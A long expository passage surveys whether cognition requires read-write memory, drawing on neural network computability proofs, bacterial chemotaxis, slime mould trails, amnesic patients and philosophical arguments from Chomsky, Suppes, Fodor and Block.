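A weakening undoes one strengthening, so a synapse can count up and down. Two counters are enough to simulate any Turing machine, so a suitable network with two such synapses can do so too. To test whether a counter is at zero, the network sends a standard pulse through the synapse. This way of reading the synapse avoids Gallistel's objection about w × r, at least for testing whether the strength is zero. Cabessa also simulated a 390-cell network that checks whether a row of 0s is followed by equally long rows of 1s and then 0s. It correctly accepted 001100 and rejected 0011101.

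The proof needs infinitely many synaptic strengths, spaced ever closer together. If a synapse had only 26 evenly spaced strengths between 0 and 1, it could not reliably count beyond 4 in this way. The network also holds its entire input in the digits of one cell's activity, and noise would quickly corrupt those digits. Cabessa says that real brain circuits certainly do not work by simulating abstract machines of this kind.

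A different construction, in *Computation with Sequences of Assemblies in a Model of the Brain* (Dabagia, Papadimitriou and Vempala, 2023), avoids storing long numbers in single quantities. It uses assemblies, which are groups of nerve cells that fire together and stand for an object or idea. The model brain has several areas with random connections. At each step, only the k cells with the strongest input in each area fire. A synapse grows stronger by a fixed percentage whenever its receiving cell fires just after its sending cell.

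Each square of the tape is an assembly with strengthened connections to two others, one representing the symbol on that square and one representing the next square. To move along the tape, the network releases one area from inhibition, which lets the next assembly fire. To write, it forms a new assembly and connects it to the chain. Successive squares cycle through three areas so that connections form in only one direction along the chain. Two such chains, one for each side of the head, work like the two stacks described earlier.

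The complete machine uses ten areas. To simulate T steps, the proof requires at least 2T² cells in each area, or 20 million in total for 1,000 steps. A million steps would require 20 trillion, hundreds of times the number of nerve cells in a human brain. The network uses up cells partly because it forms new assemblies as it writes, much as Wang's machine uses fresh tape. In simulations by Dabagia and colleagues, areas could memorise much longer sequences than a related theorem guarantees, so the true requirement may be lower. They also trained a simulated network to act as a finite automaton that recognises multiples of 3. It learned from 15 presentations of each of the automaton's 33 transitions.

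Akhlaghpour's scheme computes with RNA instead of nerve cells. It is based on combinatory logic, a system that rearranges strings of letters by fixed rules and can compute anything a Turing machine can. One rule turns Kxy into x, deleting y. Another turns Cxyz into xzy, swapping y and z. A third turns Bxyz into x(yz), adding a pair of brackets. If short sequences of nucleotides stand for the letters, an enzyme could apply such rules by cutting and rejoining an RNA strand at set positions.

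Each opening bracket must be matched with its closing bracket, and RNA does this by folding. If matching brackets have complementary sequences, they bind to each other, and one folded section can sit inside another. The scheme also includes an addressable memory. One strand carries an address followed by some content, and another carries the complementary sequence. When the two strands bind, enzymes can cut the content out of the first and insert it into the second.

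Adding two numbers this way takes about 10,000 cuts and joins. Akhlaghpour notes that the spliceosome, the cell's best-known machinery for cutting and joining RNA, takes about 30 seconds to make two cuts and one join. At that speed, 10,000 operations in sequence would take more than a day. Many of them could run in parallel, but the scheme would still need much faster enzymes or much shorter programs to support thinking. RNA also tends to fold in unintended ways, which would change the meaning of the brackets. Akhlaghpour offers the scheme as a reason to look for such a system in cells, and no one has yet found the enzymes it requires.

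### Keys, values and the hippocampus

Later research on memory in networks of nerve cells bears more directly on whether they can have an addressable memory. Gershman, Ila Fiete and Kazuki Irie reviewed it in *Key-Value Memory in the Brain* (2025). A key-value memory stores each item as a value that holds the content and a key that labels it. To retrieve an item, the system compares a query with all the keys and returns a blend of the values, giving most weight to the value whose key matches best.

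Suppose the values are distances of 30 m and 50 m, and the query matches their keys with scores of 5 and 1. A common rule makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score, which gives weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the memory returns about 30.4 m. Older network models of memory retrieve an item by matching part of its stored content, so they easily confuse items with similar content. A key-value memory can avoid this because two feeding places at nearly the same distance can have very different keys.

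Synapses could hold both the key and the value. Suppose each stored item has its own cell in a middle layer. The strengths of the synapses leading into that cell are the key, and those of the synapses leading out are the value. A query excites the cell with the best-matching key, and inhibition silences the others. Because the chosen cell fires at a standard rate, the circuit can read the strengths of its outgoing synapses and reproduce the value. Writing an item means changing the synapses of an unused cell, which has to happen quickly if the animal is to remember a single event. In 2017, Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported a fast enough process in the mouse hippocampus, where a few strong bursts of firing, or even one, can make a cell respond to a new place.

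The idea that the hippocampus holds labels for memories is older. Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna proposed in 1986 that it stores an index, like a library catalogue, while the details of an experience remain in patterns of activity in the outer layer of the brain. In their theory, reactivating an index entry brings its pattern back.

Sarthak Chandra, Fiete and colleagues made this idea precise in *Episodic and Associative Memory from Spatial Scaffolds in the Hippocampus* (2025). In their model, the addresses come from grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. Different groups of these cells have different spacings, so their combined activity repeats only after a long distance, like the rings in He and Wu's network. Changeable synapses attach content to these addresses. As the number of memories grows, recall gradually becomes less detailed, whereas in older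 network models it fails suddenly once they are full. The model shows that known types of cell could provide an addressable memory, but not that the hippocampus uses grid cells this way.

The closest evidence from a living brain comes from chickadees, which hide food and return for it later. In 2024, Selmaan Chettih, Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues published recordings from the hippocampus of these birds. Each time a bird hid a seed, a small and distinctive set of cells fired briefly, and the same set fired again when the bird retrieved that seed. The sets were unrelated even for neighbouring hiding places, although the cells that represent location responded similarly at both. The researchers compared these patterns to the codes that computers use to label stored items. The patterns behave as the keys of an addressable memory should, but the recordings do not show whether synapses or molecules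 hold the content that goes with them.

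## Observations of organisms and people with little inner memory

The fourth step of the argument, that nothing without read-write memory is a cognitive system, has to hold for creatures much simpler than chickadees. The most likely exceptions are organisms without a brain, robots that only react to their sensors, and people who can no longer form lasting memories.

### How a bacterium compares the present with the past

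The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards certain chemicals. It swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random direction. If the concentration of an attractive chemical rises as it swims, it delays its next tumble. Its runs towards the source are therefore longer than its runs away, so over time it drifts towards the source.

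A cell could detect the rise without memory by comparing the concentrations at its front and back, but Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that this would be very difficult for a bacterium. In a gradient that bacteria easily follow, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by one part in 10,000. At low concentrations, about 60 molecules would be near each end, and chance would typically change that number by about 8. A cell that instead compared concentrations a minute apart would have swum nearly 2 mm in between, and the difference would be about one part in ten.

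They tested this in a related bacterium, *Salmonella*. A mixing device changed the concentration of an attractive amino acid around the bacteria within 0.2 seconds. The concentration was then the same everywhere in the liquid, so cells that compared only their two ends would have swum normally. After a rise in concentration, the bacteria swam unusually smoothly, in some cases for up to five minutes. After a fall, they tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to recover. When the concentration had not changed, they swam normally, whether it was high or low. Something in the cells must have preserved information about the earlier concentration.

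Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Howard Berg measured the length of this memory in *E. coli* in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986). The cell compares the past second with the three seconds before it and responds to the difference.

The store consists of methyl groups, small chemical tags on the receptors that detect the attractant. It works as follows.

1. Each receptor is either active or inactive. Active receptors set off reactions that make the cell tumble.
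2. Attractant molecules that bind to the receptors make more of them inactive, so the cell tumbles less.
3. An enzyme called CheR slowly adds methyl groups to receptors, and another called CheB removes them. Methyl groups make a receptor more likely to be active.
4. CheR acts only on inactive receptors and CheB only on active ones, as *Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015) explains. After a rise in concentration, methyl groups therefore build up until the receptors are as active as before.
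5. Until then, the number of methyl groups still reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, and the mismatch with the present concentration changes how often the cell tumbles.

The receptors return to the same level of activity at any concentration. Suppose CheR would add two methyl groups a second if every receptor were inactive, and CheB would remove four a second if every receptor were active. The two rates balance when a third of the receptors are active, because 2 × ⅔ = 4 × ⅓, and this equation does not include the concentration.

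As a simplified example of the comparison, suppose the store moves halfway towards the present concentration every second, and the concentration jumps from 10 to 12.

| Second | Concentration | Store | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.75 | 0.25 |

The cell tumbles less while the difference is positive. If the concentration fell back to 10 in the next second, the difference would be about −1.9 and the cell would tumble more, although the same concentration had no such effect at the start.

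Krembel, Colin and Sourjik (2015), in *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, tested the effect of a smaller memory by making all 16 combinations of working and disabled sites in a receptor with four methylation sites. Colonies with all four sites working spread about twice as far towards an attractant as away from it, and colonies with none spread equally far both ways. Each working site widened the range of concentrations that the cells could respond to by nearly a factor of ten. But disabling a site also made the receptor behave somewhat as if it carried a methyl group, which reduced its sensitivity, so the loss of memory may not explain the whole effect. In the 1986 experiments, which avoid this problem, mutants without CheR and CheB still responded to the past second but did not compare it with the seconds before.

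*E. coli* is therefore not an exception to the fourth step, whether or not philosophers count it as cognitive, because it writes to and reads from a store that is distinct from the enzymes that control it. But the store holds little more than one fading quantity. In the simulations from *Drift velocity of bacterial chemotaxis in dynamic chemical environments*, concentrations from more than about four seconds ago have no effect. A finite automaton with a modest number of states could do the same.

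### Trails outside the body

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no nervous system. It can grow to 900 square centimetres. It is large enough to sense a gradient across its own body, so it can crawl towards food without comparing the present with the past. As it moves, it leaves behind a layer of slime.

In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) first tested whether the organism avoids this slime. They let slime moulds choose between two paths to identical food, one of them coated with old slime. Of 40 slime moulds, 39 took the clean path. When both paths were coated, they showed no preference.

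They then placed a U-shaped barrier between each slime mould and a pool of sugar solution. The sugar spread through the jelly under the barrier, so a slime mould that followed it crawled into the U and had to move away from the food to get out. On clean jelly, 23 of 24 slime moulds (96%) reached the sugar within 120 hours. On jelly coated beforehand with slime, which masked their own trails, only 8 of 24 (33%) did, and they spent almost ten times as long on ground they had already crossed. The coating did not slow the slime moulds down, and they could still find the sugar on coated jelly when there was no barrier. The loss of a readable trail is therefore the best explanation of the failures.

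The trail mainly records where the slime mould has been. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) describes later tests in more complicated mazes with long dead ends, where a readable trail did not help. To leave a dead end, the slime mould had to cross its own slime, and its tendency to avoid slime kept it from turning back quickly.

The slime mould also has memory inside its body. Reid reports that tubes in its body thicken near food and stay thicker, which affects how it responds to food it finds later. In another experiment, researchers exposed slime moulds to cold, dry air three times at regular intervals. The slime moulds slowed down each time, and slowed down again when a fourth exposure was due, though none came. They must have kept some record of the interval. The trap experiment therefore shows only that the slime mould's inner memory is often not enough to get it out of the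 trap.

Many ants mark their routes to food with pheromones, chemicals that other ants follow. An ant can follow such a trail without remembering the route or ever having taken it before. Reid compared slime moulds and ant colonies in the same kind of maze. The ants strengthen trails already in use, so they settle quickly on a good route but adapt less easily when the maze changes. Animals that can remember places also use marks. Honeybees mark flowers they have emptied, and wolves urinate where they have dug up stored food, according to The Conversation's *The brainless slime mould that remembers where it's been*.

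Whether a trail-following organism lacks the relevant memory or keeps it outside its body depends on what counts as the system. The slime mould and its trail together can write, read and extend a record, much like the maze-searching automata with pebbles. If the trail is part of the system, the fourth step still holds, but the memory need not be inside the organism. If the system is only the body, success in the trap shows that an organism can solve a problem using a record it does not carry.

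### Wells's external tape

Wells applies a similar idea to people. In his external tape hypothesis, the brain is the finite control unit of a Turing machine, and selected parts of the environment are its tape. He contrasts this with the view of Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Allen Newell, among others, that the tape is also inside the head, and that the senses write reports on it for the mind to compute with. Wells asks why a brain should copy structures in the world that it can consult directly.

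A pedestrian who has been told to walk to the first traffic lights and turn left is in a state of looking for traffic lights, and seeing the lights changes that state. A Turing machine does the same when it moves along its tape until it finds a certain symbol and then changes direction, and neither needs an inner map of the route.

The control unit still has some memory in its state. For example, Wells's three-state bracket checker enters one state when it finds a closing bracket and stays in that state while it searches for the matching opening bracket, however long that takes.

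Planning is the hardest thing to explain under this hypothesis. What a Turing machine's control unit does depends only on its state and the symbol in front of it. But people can think about things that are not in front of them, compare several courses of action, and do a sum with their eyes closed, and it is not obvious what the tape would be in these cases.

Wells offers two replies and does not choose between them. The first is that the brain has so many states that its behaviour can depend on its input in very complicated ways and over long periods. He estimates about 10³⁰ states for ten billion cells that are each on or off, but the correct figure is 2 to the power of ten billion, which has about three billion digits. But the reply does not explain how the brain organises so many states. The second reply is that a brain can learn to describe to itself the events it has experienced and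 its responses to them, and can later run through these descriptions when the events are absent. Wells admits that this may weaken the most radical version of his hypothesis, because it puts some symbols back inside the head.

*What Is Working Memory and Mental Imagery?* (Eliashberg, 2002) describes a robot with an eye, a hand and a voice that works on a tape in front of it. The robot keeps track of its state by talking to itself, since each word it utters becomes an input at the next step. After a teacher guides it through several examples of a calculation, it can do the same calculation with new figures. A more advanced version can do this without seeing the tape, by using an "imaginary" one, but Eliashberg had to give it a working memory for this. This one design doesn't prove that every design needs such a memory.

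The external tape hypothesis therefore fits long division on paper better than mental arithmetic. It also fits desert ants poorly, since they keep track of the nest's distance and direction internally. This running total could be part of the control unit's state, but the vectors ants store for several feeding places look more like entries in an inner memory.

### Robots that react, and situations that look alike

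Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built robots on the principle that the world can serve as its own model. One of them, Jonathan Connell's Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices. One part of Herbert found a can and steered towards it, and another controlled the arm. The arm began to reach out when the wheels stopped turning, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. The first part sent no signal to the second, because stopping in front of the can was enough to start the arm.

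Herbert is good evidence that a robot can do a useful job without a central map of its surroundings. But Brooks's robots did have some memory, because he built their control systems from networks of small finite automata with states, timers and registers. Another robot from his laboratory, Maja Matarić's Toto, recorded the landmarks it passed so that it could return to them.

Robots that react only to their immediate surroundings tend to get stuck in U-shaped obstacles, as the slime moulds with masked trails often did. According to Reid and colleagues, remembering only the local area was enough for the robots to escape.

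A robot without memory cannot do some tasks. It follows a memoryless policy, a rule that chooses each action from the present observation alone. Such a policy must treat two situations alike if they produce the same observation, even if they require different actions. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that confusing just two situations can make the loss in reward arbitrarily large.

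Their example amounts to a machine with two buttons, A and B, and a hidden switch. In one position of the switch, A pays 10 coins and moves the switch, while B costs 10 coins and leaves it in place. In the other position, the buttons swap effects. The machine looks the same to the player before every press.

| Rule | Result after 100 presses |
|---|---|
| Always press the same button | −980 coins at best |
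| Toss a coin each time | 0 on average |
| Alternate the buttons | 980 coins at worst |
| See the switch and press the right button | 1,000 coins |

Random choice is better than a fixed rule, but much worse than alternating, which takes only one bit of memory to keep track of which button came last.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling describe a cart with the same problem. Suppose it moves along a corridor of five squares, with an unloading bay at the left end and a loading bay at the right. The cart must repeatedly fetch a load and deliver it, but it cannot sense whether it is carrying anything. On a middle square, it should go right if it is empty and left if it is loaded, but the square looks the same either way. A memoryless rule that always goes right from that square can never deliver a load, and one that always goes left can never collect one.

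One bit solves the problem, with each rule below applying on every visit.

| What the cart sees | Bit before | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading bay | 0 or 1 | Sets the bit to 1 and goes right |
| Middle square | 1 | Goes right |
| Loading bay | 0 or 1 | Sets the bit to 0 and goes left |
| Middle square | 0 | Goes left |

The one-bit cart makes a round trip in eight moves. A cart that tosses a fair coin on each middle square to choose its direction takes 32 on average. In a corridor of 101 squares, the one-bit cart takes 200 moves and the coin-tossing cart takes 20,000 on average.

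Peshkin and colleagues treat the bit as an external memory, like a string tied around a finger. The cart can change the bit and then sense it along with its surroundings. A switch inside the cart would work equally well. The cart would not need the bit if it could sense the weight of its load, so a better sensor can sometimes replace a memory.

Peshkin and colleagues note that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many tasks where the observations are incomplete. They also report that Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

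These results show that a memoryless system cannot do any task that requires different actions in situations its senses cannot tell apart. They do not show that such a task requires a tape, since the cart with its one bit of memory is a finite automaton. If the cart had to take each load to one of 20 destinations, and could read the destination only at the loading bay, five bits would be enough to remember it.

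### People who cannot form lasting memories

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain of Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. After the operation, Molaison could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had happened. In 1957, Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he had an IQ of 112 and scored 67 on a memory test. The average on both tests is 100.

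Molaison could still repeat about six digits immediately after hearing them, which is close to normal. Telling all possible six-digit strings apart requires memory equivalent to 20 two-way switches. But he could not increase this capacity through practice. In a 1966 study by David Drachman and Jacob Arbit, people without brain damage learned strings of up to 20 digits by hearing them repeatedly. Molaison could not learn a string one digit longer than his usual limit even after 25 repetitions.

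He could also hold a number for much longer if nothing interrupted him. Milner asked him to remember 584, and he still remembered it 15 minutes later. He explained that the digits add up to 17, that taking away the 8 leaves 9, and that 9 divides into 5 and 4. Soon after the conversation moved on, he had forgotten both the number and being asked to remember it. His reasoning helped to preserve the number, but it depended on a short-term store that he kept refreshing.

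Molaison also kept some of his long-term memory, including his language and many facts from before the operation. In this respect he was rather like the music box, which can play its tune but cannot record a new one. But he could learn some skills. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. His tracing improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done it before.

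Molaison's case is strong evidence that a person can think without being able to store new facts for more than a few minutes, but it is no evidence that a person could think without any changeable memory. Even a short sentence would make no sense to a listener who had forgotten its beginning by the time it ended.

Another patient, K.F., had nearly the opposite problem. Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice reported in 1969 that he could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits but had normal long-term learning. His short-term memory was better for things he saw than for things he heard. So a severe loss of one kind of short-term memory can also leave much of a person's thinking intact. Neither patient had lost both short-term and long-term memory, so neither case refutes the fourth step.

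People with amnesia can sometimes replace part of the missing memory with external records. In 1997, Barbara Wilson and colleagues described a man known as J.C., who became amnesic while studying law. Over several years he developed a system of notebooks, alarms and recordings that allowed him to live alone and work for himself. External records helped the British musician Clive Wearing less. After a brain infection left him severely amnesic in 1985, he kept a diary but used it mostly to write, over and over, that he had just woken up for the first time. He crossed out earlier entries because he did not believe them.

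J.C.'s system is close to what Wells describes, in which a brain consults and updates a store in its surroundings. But the notes worked for J.C. because he could hold a fact long enough to write it down and had learned the habit of checking his records. Wearing could also read and write, but he did not accept what he read as a record of his own past.

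## Philosophical arguments about memory as a precondition of cognition

The statement that cognition requires memory can express three claims. It can be about the meaning of the word "cognition", as "every husband is married" is about the meaning of "husband". It can be about every possible system, since physics and mathematics might rule out cognition without memory even if the word's meaning does not. Or it can be only about minds like ours, which leaves open whether other kinds of mind could do without memory.

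Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. How people use the word bears on the claim about meaning. A proof could establish the claim about every possible system, and one counterexample would refute it. The claim about minds like ours depends on experiments.

Pantano claims that every possible cognitive system needs read-write memory. He supports this with automata theory, which cannot establish what the word "cognition" means. Gallistel and King, Piccinini, and Granger defend the claim that minds like ours need read-write memory, though they disagree about what kind of memory those minds have. Wells also defends this claim, but he puts much of the memory outside the head. Few writers directly defend the claim that cognition requires read-write memory by definition, although it follows from some definitions of cognition.

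### What counts as cognition

Theorists of "minimal cognition" attribute cognition to very simple organisms. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela held in the 1970s that living is itself a process of cognition, which would include every bacterium and every plant. In 2006, Marc van Duijn, Fred Keijzer and Daan Franken proposed a narrower view, that cognition begins with the coordination of sensing and movement. On this view, a bacterium shows cognition when it swims up a chemical gradient, but not when it only starts making enzymes to digest a new sugar. The philosopher Fred Adams rejects such extensions of the term. He holds that a cognitive state must have a meaning, so that it can be false, and that nothing in a bacterium meets this condition.

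Whether cognition requires memory depends partly on what counts as cognitive. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described carts with a light sensor and a motorised wheel on each side. In one of them, each sensor drives the opposite wheel, so a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and the cart turns towards the lamp. This cart coordinates sensing and movement without memory. Anyone who counts it as cognitive has to give up the claim that every possible cognitive system needs memory. Others may say it is not cognitive because it is not alive or because its states have no meaning, but neither reason concerns memory.

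Some researchers include memory in their lists of basic cognitive abilities. Cognition then requires memory by definition, but only in the weak sense that the past makes some difference to what the system does. *E. coli* meets this requirement with its methyl groups.

Pantano's account of cognition suggests a more substantial reason for requiring memory. He conjectures that a system can identify a regularity only by finding coincidences between two or more structures. To notice that today's sunrise resembles yesterday's, a system must have stored some information about yesterday's. But a circuit without feedback can compare structures that are present at the same time, such as a butterfly's two wings. His account therefore makes memory necessary for finding regularities over time, but not all regularities.

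### Grammar, conditioning and the number of states

The best-known argument that human minds need more than a fixed set of states comes from grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), the linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that English has pairs of words, such as "if" and "then" or "either" and "or", that can enclose whole sentences. An enclosed sentence can contain another pair, as in "If either the train is late or the road is closed, then we will stay here". A device that produced all the English sentences and nothing else would have to keep track of any number of unfinished pairs. No finite automaton can do this, for the same reason that none can check balanced brackets.

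People lose track of nested clauses after two or three levels, so the argument depends on treating this as a limit on their memory, not on the rules they know. Chomsky defended that view by comparing grammar with multiplication. Someone who has learned to multiply knows a rule for numbers of any length, even though nobody can multiply very long numbers without paper.

In 1968, Thomas Bever, Jerry Fodor and Merrill Garrett made a similar argument against associationism. *Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this family of theories from the British empiricists through the behaviourists to modern connectionists. On these theories, thinking of one thing tends to bring to mind whatever the thinker's past experience has linked with it. Bever and his colleagues argued that associationism allows links only between items that can occur in behaviour.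 The natural rule for strings that read the same in both directions, such as abba, is to put the same letter on both ends of something already symmetrical. But "something already symmetrical" is not a letter, so it never appears in the learner's behaviour and cannot be one of the linked items.

In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (1969), the philosopher Patrick Suppes defended conditioning with a theorem. He proved that for every finite automaton whose states are all reachable, some model of an organism becomes equivalent to it in the limit as conditioning continues. The automaton's inputs are the stimuli, and its states are the organism's own responses. In Suppes's example, a rat in a maze sees a black or a white card at each junction, and the reward depends on both the card and the rat's previous turn.

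| Previous turn | Card | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

A black card means "turn the same way as last time" and a white card means "turn the other way". A rat that learned this would be a two-state automaton that keeps track of whether the number of white cards so far is odd or even. The length of the maze would make no difference.

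Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether rats could learn to behave like simple automata, but Phoebe Diebold and Ebbey Ebbesen had already trained two pigeons to do so, in sequences of several hundred responses with an error rate below 1%. This is weaker evidence of memory than it seems. Suppes explains in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* (1969), a reply to the computer scientist Michael Arbib, that the experimenters displayed a stimulus marking the bird's previous response. The pigeon had to learn what to do in each situation, but it did not have to remember its last response.

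Suppes accepted that this device would not work for language or arithmetic. For those, he suggested that the organism carries traces of earlier stimuli or makes internal responses. Both are changeable states, so the theory still needs memory, though not a separate store.

The theorem refutes the idea that conditioning can produce only simple reflexes, but it does not answer the proof by Bever and his colleagues, because no finite automaton can recognise symmetrical strings of every length. Suppes left such languages for a later paper. He dismissed the proof as "a melange of confusions from end to end" without saying what the confusions were.

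Arbib asked a more practical question, whether an organism could learn so many states in time. He considered a plan with eight components, each with four states, which gives 4⁸, or 65,536, combined states. Such plans consist of loops like the one for hammering a nail, in which a person checks whether the nail is flush, hits it, and checks again. If each combined state requires a separate response to each of two stimuli, the organism has 131,072 connections to learn. At one connection per second, this would take a day and a half. With sixteen components, it would take more than 270 years.

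Suppes replied that Arbib had not proved that any particular task needs so many states. Adding numbers in columns needs only two, though it seems to need many. He also pointed out that a person can easily toss a coin 100 times, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible results, because the process passes through only a few of its possible states. He conjectured that even language would need far fewer states than anyone expected.

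Neither column addition nor coin tossing helps Suppes much as an example. Column addition needs only two states because the digits stay on the page, where the pupil can look at them in pairs. Someone tossing a coin does the same thing regardless of earlier results, but a speaker has to respond correctly to whichever sentence comes up. Suppes agreed that an organism would not have enough time to learn a very large number of states one by one. Arbib's question is a better argument against unorganised states than any proof about sentences of unlimited length, because it applies to creatures with finite lives.

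### Related thoughts

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) makes another argument that does not depend on unlimited length. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity and explained it by proposing that thoughts consist of parts that the mind can rearrange. A network of associated units does not guarantee systematicity, because someone could wire up a unit for the first thought and leave out the second.

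The proposal would let a mind represent many thoughts with few units. Among 1,000 people, there are 999,000 thoughts of the form "x loves y" in which x and y are different people, and a mind with one unit for each thought would need that many units. A mind with two places, one for the person who loves and one for the person loved, would need only a way to put any of the 1,000 names in either place. Twenty two-way switches would be enough to store the two names, ten for each place. The places are a small read-write memory because their contents change from one thought to the next.

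Systematicity therefore directly supports the case for a rewritable store, but only a small one that holds the current thought. It does not require a large store where a person could look up what they learned last year.

Paul Smolensky replied that a network can do the same with patterns of activity. In his scheme, the network multiplies the pattern for each person by the pattern for that person's role and adds up the results. Suppose John and the role of lover are both (1, 0), and the girl and the role of loved one are both (0, 1). Then "John loves the girl" activates two of the four cells in a two-by-two grid, and "the girl loves John" activates the other two, so the network can read off who has which role. The grid is itself a store that the network can change and consult, so Smolensky's reply is about the form of the store and does not challenge the need for one.

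Fodor and Pylyshyn also observed that an engineer can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its rules, whereas adding units to a network changes the connections that make up its rules. Casares draws the same distinction between a machine's processor and its tape.

A common objection to Fodor's theory is that nobody has found symbols in the brain. Gallistel (2018), in *The neurobiological bases for the computational theory of mind*, agrees that the objection would succeed if synapses stored memories. He regards the synaptic theory as the old theory of association restated in neurobiological terms, and argues that associations cannot readily serve as symbols. He therefore rejects the synaptic theory. A reader who thinks the evidence for molecular storage is weak can accept his conditional and reject symbols instead. Smolensky's grid suggests a third option, because it is made of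 ordinary network activity but has parts that the network can rearrange.

### Block's table

All these arguments infer what is inside people from what they can do. The philosopher Ned Block challenged such inferences in 1981 with an imaginary machine. Programmers write down every possible one-hour typed conversation in which one party comes across as a sensible person. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

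McDermott quotes Block's verdict that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. McDermott points out that the table must also contain pauses. A person will probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would be recognisable as a machine. The person pauses because the division takes time, whereas the machine pauses because somebody wrote the pause into the table beforehand.

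Block's machine, sometimes called a mere look-up table, needs memory. It has to keep track of either the conversation so far or its current position in a tree of possible conversations. In the tree version, it is a finite automaton with a state for each position. A memoryless table would have to receive the whole conversation again with every new sentence. The machine is therefore not evidence that a system could hold a conversation without memory, but it does show that sensible conversation within a fixed time limit does not logically require a store separate from the rules.

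*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) applies a related argument to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The paper proves that if the rulebook can answer every arithmetic problem, its arithmetic part must be a procedure, because a table would need infinitely many entries. The proof does not apply to Block's machine, because only finitely many problems fit into its hour of typing. The only obstacle to building that machine's table is that it would be far too large.

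McDermott also rejects Block's verdict. If someone had a program that modelled a human mind, software could rewrite it step by step, computing results in advance and storing them, as programmers already do to speed up ordinary programs. Each rewrite would preserve the program's behaviour, and the last would produce a table. McDermott argues that if the original program was intelligent, Block's argument does not rule out that the table is too.

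If McDermott is right, an automaton with an astronomical number of states and no separate store could be cognitive, so the claim that cognition requires read-write memory is false in its narrow sense. If Block is right, the automaton is not a counterexample, because it does not work anything out. But giving it an addressable memory for its prepared answers would not make it any more intelligent, so its lack of read-write memory is not why it fails to be cognitive.

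### Cognition without stored symbols

Some philosophers deny that cognition is computation. Tim van Gelder's *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995) compares two ways of keeping a steam engine at a constant speed. A computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate a correction, adjust the steam valve and start again. It would need to store the measurement and the target. The governor that James Watt used in the eighteenth century has two weighted arms on a spindle that the engine turns. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the valve.

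If the arms have length l and the spindle turns at a steady speed ω, they settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

cos θ = g / (lω²),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38° at 5 radians a second and about 57° at 6. The valve's position changes the engine's speed, which in turn changes the angle. Nothing in the device passes through separate steps or manipulates symbols, and van Gelder denied that the angle represents the speed in any useful sense. He suggested that cognitive systems may be more like Watt's governor than like computers.

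William Bechtel replied that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the governor uses it to set the valve. Whether or not he is right, the governor has a state. If the engine suddenly speeds up, the arms take a moment to swing out, and meanwhile their angle depends partly on the earlier speed. Van Gelder's example therefore counts against the need for a store of symbols, but not against the need for memory in the broad sense.

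The governor is also an easy case, because the engine's speed acts on it all the time. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued in 1994 that some problems are "representation-hungry" because they concern things that are absent, do not exist or have no simple physical signature. A desert ant heading for a feeder it visited yesterday faces such a problem. A dynamical theory can describe the ant too, but its equations must include some quantity that carries yesterday's direction forward to today.

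Computation may include more than the proofs about automata cover. Petters and Jung (2024), in *We should only look for the Computational Mind beyond the scope*, list seven features that the standard theory leaves out, including interaction with the outside world, several processes at once, and operation in real time. They accept that none of these changes which functions a machine can compute, but they object that many mental phenomena are not functions from a finite input to a finite output. In one kind of model, inputs arrive in random order regardless of what the model does, while in another, each action helps determine the next input, as when a person turns to look at something.

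Their point weakens the argument from automata theory in both directions. An organism that acts on its surroundings can sometimes arrange them so that it has less to remember, as the cart in the corridor could if it were able to leave itself a mark. But it may need memory even to compute a simple function if it has to respond at a particular moment, after the relevant signal has gone.

### Feedback and consciousness

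Whether consciousness requires memory is a separate question. A system might solve problems without experiencing anything, and an animal might feel pain without reasoning, so proving that either cognition or consciousness requires memory would not show that the other does.

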